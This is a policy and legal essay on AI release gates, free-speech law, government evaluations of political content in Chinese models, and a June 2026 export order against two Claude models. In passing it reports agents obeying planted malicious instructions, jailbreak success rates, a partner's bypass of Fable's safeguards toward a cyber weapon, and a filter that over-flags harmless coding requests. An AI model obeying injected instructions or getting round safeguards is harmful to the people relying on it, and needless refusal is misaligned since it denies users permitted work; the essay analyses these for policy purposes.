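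The closest ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, as AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) reports. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warned that denying protection would give the government "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The parties later settled, so the case produced no definitive answer, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

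Models increasingly act as well as talk, which weakens the claim that a gate restricts expression. An agent that breaks into a network is not conveying an idea. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent gains access to a computer, a person is doing the "accessing" under federal hacking law. The court thus applied an ordinary law about conduct to the agent's actions. The case is less clear for a chatbot that explains how to break into the same network, since it produces only text.

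The right to receive speech does not depend on whether an AI system has rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court held that a bookseller could not be strictly liable for every book in the shop, because a bookseller who feared liability would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to them. At a September panel discussion transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Barthold added that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, although Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

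Mark and Scher reply that a sound does not become speech because someone hears it, and give the example of a falling tree. This reply is weak for chatbots, because their users ask questions and get answers in plain language. A better reply is that a right to information does not include a right to every tool that supplies it. In *Corley*, the court held that people who may lawfully copy parts of a film have no right to copy them by their preferred method. But a gate that withholds a general-purpose model also withholds its answers about tax law and Shakespeare, so this premise remains the most convincing of the three.

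A gate that acts before a model's release is a prior restraint only if it restricts expression. Drug approval also comes before release, but it is not a prior restraint because a drug is not speech. Mark and Scher call a release licence an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts may accept if it has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify a refusal. They also concede that, because most safety tests examine text, a court could decide that the tests discriminate by content and apply strict scrutiny. Training a model to pass the tests can also shift the opinions it expresses.

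A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend than a restriction on models. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would need hard evidence of danger to defend it.

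The prior-restraint argument is strong against a gate on what a chatbot says but weak against one on what an agent can do. It fails for model weights mainly because judges could accept that weights are partly speech and still apply *Corley*.

### How the wording changes the result

Suppose Congress lets an agency delay a model's release under one of two definitions. The first covers a model that, working alone, takes control of at least 20 of 50 fully updated test networks. The second covers a model that "readily produces harmful narratives".

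| Test | Intrusion gate | Narrative gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Developers can run the test and count the networks | Nobody can know in advance which narratives are "harmful" |
| Overbreadth | Covers models with lawful uses, but not because of what they say | Covers satire, history, campaign speeches and fiction |
| Content and viewpoint | Evaluators need not judge any message | Officials must judge the message, and may judge the view |
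| Incitement | Not relevant, since the gate is not aimed at advocacy | Few narratives are meant and likely to cause imminent crime |
| Probable standard | Intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley* | Strict scrutiny, as in *Reed* |

An official applying the narrative gate might count a story blaming the central bank for a recession as harmful, but not one praising the bank, which would be viewpoint discrimination. Replacing "harmful narratives" with "content about political matters" would treat critics and supporters alike but still single out a topic. In October 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel kept a California law on hold for that reason. The law barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. Tallman (2026), in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on those topics and on whose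 opinion the speaker was communicating. A persuasion threshold limited to political issues would face the same problem, even if it measured shifts to the left and right equally.

The intrusion gate might not survive a free-speech challenge. A judge could ask why the agency blocked the whole model if the developer had offered to release it without access to hacking tools. Drafters can meet that objection by requiring the agency to accept any safeguard that brings the model below the threshold. The gate would then restrict the dangerous function without restricting the model's use for essays and translations.

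A gate triggered by detailed instructions for nerve agents falls between these two. Evaluators would have to read the text, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. But this is the kind of content-based rule most likely to survive it, because preventing mass poisoning is a compelling interest and a definition limited to instructions that are not publicly available would cover little political or artistic speech.

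### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information but lets governments restrict it on three conditions, which European courts apply instead of levels of scrutiny. The restriction must have a legal basis whose effects people can foresee (legality), pursue a listed purpose such as national security or public safety (legitimate aim), and be necessary in a democratic society, which requires it to be proportionate to that aim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions for the AI Act.

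The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) that legality requires a rule to be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct. The term "harmful narratives" would probably be too vague to meet that standard. The intrusion gate would probably satisfy the legality and legitimate-aim requirements, so the main dispute would be over proportionality.

Two further cases suggest how that dispute might go. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Court accepted a temporary ban on reporting a former spy's memoirs, but only until the book went on sale in the United States. A ban on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded would be similarly hard to justify. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the Court found a violation because Turkish authorities had blocked all of Google Sites over one page, which also cut off a student's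 unrelated academic website. A ban on an entire general-purpose model because of one capability would be open to the same objection, though a model's abilities are harder to separate than web pages.

European law leaves more room for rules about propaganda than American law does. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on broadcasts by RT France, a Russian state channel, after the invasion of Ukraine. That result is hard to reconcile with *Lamont*. A precisely worded European gate aimed at covert influence operations by foreign states could therefore survive where an American one might fail.

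### What courts cannot fix

Courts are slow compared with AI development, as Bernstein's eight-year case showed. Plaintiffs can ask for a temporary order while a case continues, but they have to act quickly. In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, arguing that the law was overbroad. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

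Courts' deference on national security is a further obstacle, though it has limits. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and ruled on August 27 that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism.

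That ruling came six months after the first penalties, and Anthropic had unusually good evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after most of its actions, and the President had publicly called the company "radical left". A judge would have much less to examine if an official said nothing in public and relied on a classified capability test.

Informal pressure often produces no order that anyone can challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials cannot coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it dismissed a case about pressure on social media platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them harm. A researcher who loses access to a model after a private phone call between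 an agency and a developer would have the same difficulty. The Department of War gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and that ultimatum became public evidence only because the company refused and sued.

Many companies will prefer not to sue, because they sell to the government, need its licences and may expect to negotiate a better result in private. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to penalise AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, has asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to sue, meaning an injury direct enough for a court to hear the case.

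Customers may be able to challenge government limits on model access in court. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on June 23 over the June 2026 order that cut off two Claude models, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argues, among other things, that the models' outputs are "informational materials", which a federal sanctions law protects from control, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* But Anthropic restored public access to one of the models, Fable, on July 1, so the judge may never need to decide the question. And a customer whose request a company refuses out of caution, without any order to do so, usually has no First Amendment claim.

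## When evaluators measure political content

A government can make political content part of AI safety without changing any legal definition. An official testing body adds a political test and publishes the score beside its security results. Legislators, buyers and cloud companies then treat the whole set as a safety grade. This requires no vote and leaves developers with no order to challenge in court.

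Suppose a bank accepts only models that average at least 80 across three published tests, two on security and one on political answers. A model that scores 90 on both security tests and 40 on political answers averages 73 and fails, while one that scores 75, 75 and 95 averages 82 and passes, despite doing worse on both security tests.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to NIST, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and both security flaws and censorship might put developers, consumers and national security at risk.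 The plan called for tests of "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (quoted in Khanna's 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary).

In its security tests, CAISI built AI agents and planted malicious instructions in their work. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

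For the political test, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It then measured how often the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such narratives as the American models.

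TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports figures of 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, and 2 to 3% for the American models. If each figure is a share of 190 single answers, the English gap is about ten answers against five, which could be chance. The Chinese figure is about 23 answers, which is unlikely to be chance.

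Politicians drew conclusions about the models as a whole. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd cited only the security flaws but praised CAISI for helping developers avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd 2026).

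Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing standards that cover "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as hijacking and hidden backdoors. Any model that passed "would be considered safe", and the results would also help the Commerce Department decide which Chinese models to restrict. NIST cannot make its standards binding, but the article describes how one became a requirement. NIST's guide to protecting sensitive unclassified information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts.

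### Later tests

In late 2025, CAISI repeated the political test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This time it published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the questions, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's original ones. On the same expanded test, Kimi was about as censored as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and less censored in English. These results are hard to reconcile with Just Security's claim that CAISI found alignment deepening with every new Chinese model in both languages.

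CAISI then stopped reporting political scores. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capabilities and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), from July, adds agent security and safeguards against misuse but has no political test. In August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that this left a "critical gap" and asked whether the tests would resume.

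Measurements of political content could resume without any change of mandate. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations of national-security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the center's remit also includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, which is broad enough to cover both a hidden backdoor and an answer about Taiwan.

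The private testing company Vals AI has since put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, partly to help companies and governments choose between them (Ozerov 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). An answer counts as leaning towards China if, among other things, it agrees with official positions or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This definition is broader than CAISI's category of inaccurate and misleading narratives, because a model could count as pro-China for correctly saying that extreme poverty in China has fallen sharply since 1980.

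### Is censorship a security problem?

The best argument for testing political content is that a foreign government has shaped the product in a way its users cannot see. A European company might build a customer-service chatbot on a Chinese model and unknowingly pass on Beijing's account of history. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this influence, but it does not always persist. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that said there was.

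Political training may also cause ordinary security flaws. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If so, a programmer whose prompt mentions a Tibetan charity could receive less secure code than other programmers. This is a security finding, and evaluators can confirm it by inspecting the code, without taking a political position.

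Critics reply that the narrative test grades opinions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and that outsiders cannot check the results because the benchmarks are private. Hartford, who makes uncensored models, overstates part of the case by saying that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, since it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

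The complaint about American bias is stronger. CAISI put the same questions to the American models, but all the questions concerned China. A model that repeated the US government's misleading claims about an American war would lose no points. The complaint applies more to questions about Taiwan's proper status, which is a political dispute, than to whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, which is a matter of record. A single "alignment" score doesn't show which kind of answer produced it.

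None of this makes publication improper. A government may criticise foreign propaganda, and buyers can use the information. The problem arises when a model's release depends on the same score.

### China's content assessment

In China, political content is openly part of the security assessment. Under the 2023 generative AI rules, services offered to the public must pass a security assessment if they could influence opinion or mobilise people. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the technical requirements published in 2024 as the standard for that assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it risks failing the mandatory assessment.

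The requirements name 31 risks in five groups:

1. Content that violates "core socialist values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography.
2. Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
3. Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
4. Violations of individual rights, including privacy and reputation.
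5. Inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice.

The 2024 text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on which the national standard builds, sets these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
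| Answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model that answers 16 of the 300 forbidden questions therefore fails. It cannot pass by refusing everything either, because the last test measures needless refusals and includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model must give acceptable answers to these questions, so a developer cannot stay neutral by having it decline to discuss them. Western evaluators could still usefully copy the idea of measuring needless refusals.

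The political categories were in the text from the start, so this is over-inclusion by design rather than scope creep. The requirements are also too narrow, because the 2024 text mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons in a general warning about long-term risks but gives them no category or pass mark of their own. A chatbot could fail because of its answers on national unity without anyone measuring how much it helps users with a pathogen.

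### The American purchasing order

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means accurate and open about uncertainty. Neutrality means developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

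The order treats neutrality in a partisan way. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a harmful ideology and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but it names no right-wing equivalent. One of the cases that motivated it, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, concerned accuracy. But an official who tested a model's answers on whether systemic racism exists would be grading a viewpoint.

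Even so, a purchasing condition is much less restrictive than a release gate. An agency that rejects a model decides only what its own staff will use, and the company can still sell the model to everyone else. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), holding that the government may set terms for a programme it funds but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside that programme.

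The economic difference can be smaller than the legal one. Suppose federal contracts bring a company $200 million a year. If a separate government version costs $20 million, the company can make one and leave its public model unchanged. If it costs $300 million, the company must either give up the contracts or change the model for everyone. Federal buyers may also come to rely on official tests, since NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation during federal purchasing.

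### The UK's narrower remit

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's researchers still helped write a *Science* study of how politically persuasive chatbots are, so the new remit did not exclude every political subject.

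The change makes the institute's results clearer. In July 2026, it assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 with CAISI, and the published assessment covered cyber capabilities and safeguards. CAISI reported that Kimi's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, a finding that readers could accept even if they disagreed with British foreign policy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the security institute's remit. Bias can do serious damage without any attack. In December 2024 the *Guardian* had reported that a government system for detecting benefit fraud flagged people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. Supporters of the change can answer that equality and data-protection regulators already deal with such systems, but those regulators usually act after a system is deployed and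 do not routinely test frontier models. Removing bias from a security institute's remit is defensible only if another body has the staff and access to measure it.

### Which results may trigger a gate

A test result should be able to trigger a gate only if it measures a step towards the severe harm that the rule names and evaluators can score it without deciding which political view is right. Other results can be published for information.

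| Test | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys planted malicious instructions | Gate, if the attack could cause the named harm | Evaluators can observe what the agent does |
| Model writes weaker code when a prompt mentions Tibet | Gate, on the same condition | Evaluators score the code, whatever they think about Tibet |
| Model denies the 1989 killings | Information | The answer is false, but is not a step towards mass casualties |
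| Model supports Beijing's claim to Taiwan | Information | Evaluators would have to take a side |
| Model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently by sex | Information, and evidence under discrimination law | The harm is real but depends on how an employer uses the model |

Evaluators should report political-content results and dangerous-capability results in separate documents, with no combined score. They should publish their political questions, since doing so carries none of the danger of publishing a weapons test, and ask every model comparable questions about their own government. The law that creates the release gate should say that officials may not rely on the political-content results to delay or block a release.

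This rule would let a model that spreads state propaganda reach the public, which would be harmful if millions of people used it for news. Officials could still require companies to disclose which model a chatbot is built on, or act on evidence that a foreign state controls the developer. In 2024, as Just Security recounts, the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, a decision that did not require judging anyone's opinions.

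## Catch-all powers and the June 2026 order against two Claude models

Keeping political scores out of a release gate protects little if officials can restrict a model without using the gate. A catch-all power lets officials control an unlisted item because of its user, its use or its risk. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used such a power to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, three days after their release.

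### Why lists need a backstop

Companies can design products to fall just below a fixed limit, as Nvidia did after the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed). Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a 600-gigabyte link and a score of 4,992, based on 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a 400-gigabyte link. It later sold the H800, a version of its faster H100 with the same change.

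Officials had included the link speed because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, and slow links between chips slow down training. But a slower link hindered Chinese developers much less than a slower chip would have. In October 2023 the department dropped the link condition and controlled any AI chip for data centres that scored 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area.

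| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, one of which began at 2,400. The chip was slow at training, but it could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when running a finished model, and the 2023 limits did not cover it. In April 2025 the government closed this gap by telling Nvidia in a letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

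The A800 remained legal to export for about a year, which is the best argument for a power that works faster than rewriting a list. But slow rulemaking explains only part of the delay, because officials could have sent Nvidia a letter about the A800 at any time. Officials also cannot list a danger that nobody has foreseen, such as a fault discovered in a model's safeguards after release.

### End-use controls and is-informed letters

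An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item. A company can normally ship an ordinary steel pump to most countries without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the buyer will use the pump to make nerve gas. The United States expanded these controls in the early 1990s, after Iraq built up its weapons programmes partly with goods that no control list covered.

The exporter may not know what the buyer intends, while the government may have intelligence that it cannot publish. The Commerce Department can address this by sending one company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a licence for something that does not need one under the published list. The department does not have to publish the letter or invite comments. A competitor that has not received a letter can keep selling an equivalent product.

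Officials can later turn a letter into a general rule. On August 26, 2022, the department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Six weeks later the department published the limits described above, which applied to every company.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners access to Claude Mythos 5 for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two have the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

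At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied until further notice, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. This export control covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as the encryption and intrusion-software rules had once covered foreign students in American laboratories. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

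That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had evaluated the risk of diversion and judged the safeguards appropriate for these users. He kept the other requirements in force and reserved the right to change them (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

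The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and public access to Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

### How serious was the danger?

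Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but did not explain what evidence had led the department to that view. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

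Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the problem as narrow. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor, known software flaws and had found no harmful result. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The statement does not mention a request to withdraw the model.

Anthropic later identified the partner as Amazon, whose researchers had written the report that led to the order. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the report's most serious result with eight other models, and all eight matched it, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

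This is an argument about uplift, and Kimi is the most useful comparison because officials could have restricted OpenAI's models with another letter but could not have withdrawn a Chinese model. If Kimi offers the same help, blocking Fable prevents little of the harm. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders have no comparable account from the government.

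It was still reasonable for the government to investigate its concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards keep its users from those abilities, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a general way around them. An official who learned of a partial bypass within days of the release could reasonably worry about a wider one. But that worry applies to every powerful model with imperfect safeguards. Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber abilities.

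Both sides also cite the same testing body. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the public cannot compare them without CAISI's results.

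Anthropic responded by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and still does even though the order is no longer in effect.

### Did the law allow it?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a statute about emerging technologies essential to national security (50 U.S.C. 4817) and a regulation about diversion to military intelligence (section 744.22(b)).

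The statute can cover exports to any country, and it expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". But the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* limits these controls to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. The regulation allows a letter without that process, but it applies to military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. To bar a Canadian lawyer from Fable overnight, the department needed both the statute's coverage of all countries and the regulation's permission to skip the interagency process.

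The government's best reply is that "interim" controls would be little use if officials had to complete a public consultation first. That argument fits the purpose of the word "interim" but not the rest of the sentence, which refers to technology already "identified". Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. His answer was about licence review, so it did not settle whether the government had to identify the models as an emerging technology before restricting them.

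**Is remote access an export?** When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls and only the answer crosses the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the technology or source code isn't transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill suggests legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

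One argument the government could make for treating access as an export is that access may give away some of the technology. Foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that the rules already deal with a similar risk. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

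The other argument is that the models' answers can themselves be "technology", which export rules define to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers about tax law and poetry, and identified no controlled item that they would help to build.

The department's authority is clearest over the model's weights, since a foreign government with a copy of them could run the model without Anthropic. A control on weights would have affected foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary customers. It might also have removed some of the engineers needed to fix the safeguards from that work.

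The department could not simply apply an existing list entry. The obvious candidate was the Biden administration's entry for model weights, but the Trump administration had abandoned it in May 2025, and it would not clearly have covered access through a website. Officials could have written a new entry, but they would have had to describe what made Fable more dangerous than the models they left alone.

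The statute also bars the Secretary from using this power over anything described in section 1702(b), the part of federal sanctions law that contains the "informational materials" exemption. Legion LegalTech relies on that exemption in its lawsuit, so this limit could matter in court. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company also claims the order exceeded the 2018 export-control act and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable.

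The case for controlling the weights is much stronger than the case for a worldwide ban on access, which looks weak. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the decision may have been justified even if the powers behind it were a poor fit. A government that discovers a real emergency has to use the laws that exist at the time.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the export order, during the dispute over military uses of Claude described earlier. That label is meant for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying.

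The department had good reason to care about its contract terms, because a commander cannot plan around a tool that the supplier may withdraw from a lawful mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that judges gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the department could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

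The evidence of a sabotage risk was weak. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no access to its models once the government installed them in national-security systems, and could not enforce its restrictions by technical means. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Days before labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel its services, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Besides finding retaliation, the court held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk and had not received due process before being penalized.

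The government also used a separate procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, and has done better in another court under that law. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

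Because of this history, some observers saw the June order as further punishment, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The evidence for that reading is limited. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks. But the department had published no standard it could use to show that it was treating Anthropic like everyone else. Clear criteria would protect honest officials from this suspicion, and would also protect companies if officials were dishonest.

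### Limits that keep the speed

A letter can be right on the day officials send it and wrong two weeks later. Suppose they value a day without the model at 1, and a day's protection from a real danger at 9. By the formula *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), a block is justified if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10%. After one credible warning and no testing, they might reasonably put that chance at 20%. If tests then show that weaker models offer the same help, it might fall to 3%, and the block would no longer be worth its cost. (These numbers are invented.)

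An expiry date makes officials repeat this comparison. A letter could lapse after 30 days unless the department renewed it based on new findings. The government would then have to justify continuing the restriction even if the company never sued. The June letter had no end date, and the law behind it has none either. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that earlier export-control statutes did expire. But a company could delay testing until its letter lapsed, so the law should let officials renew a letter when the company has withheld access.

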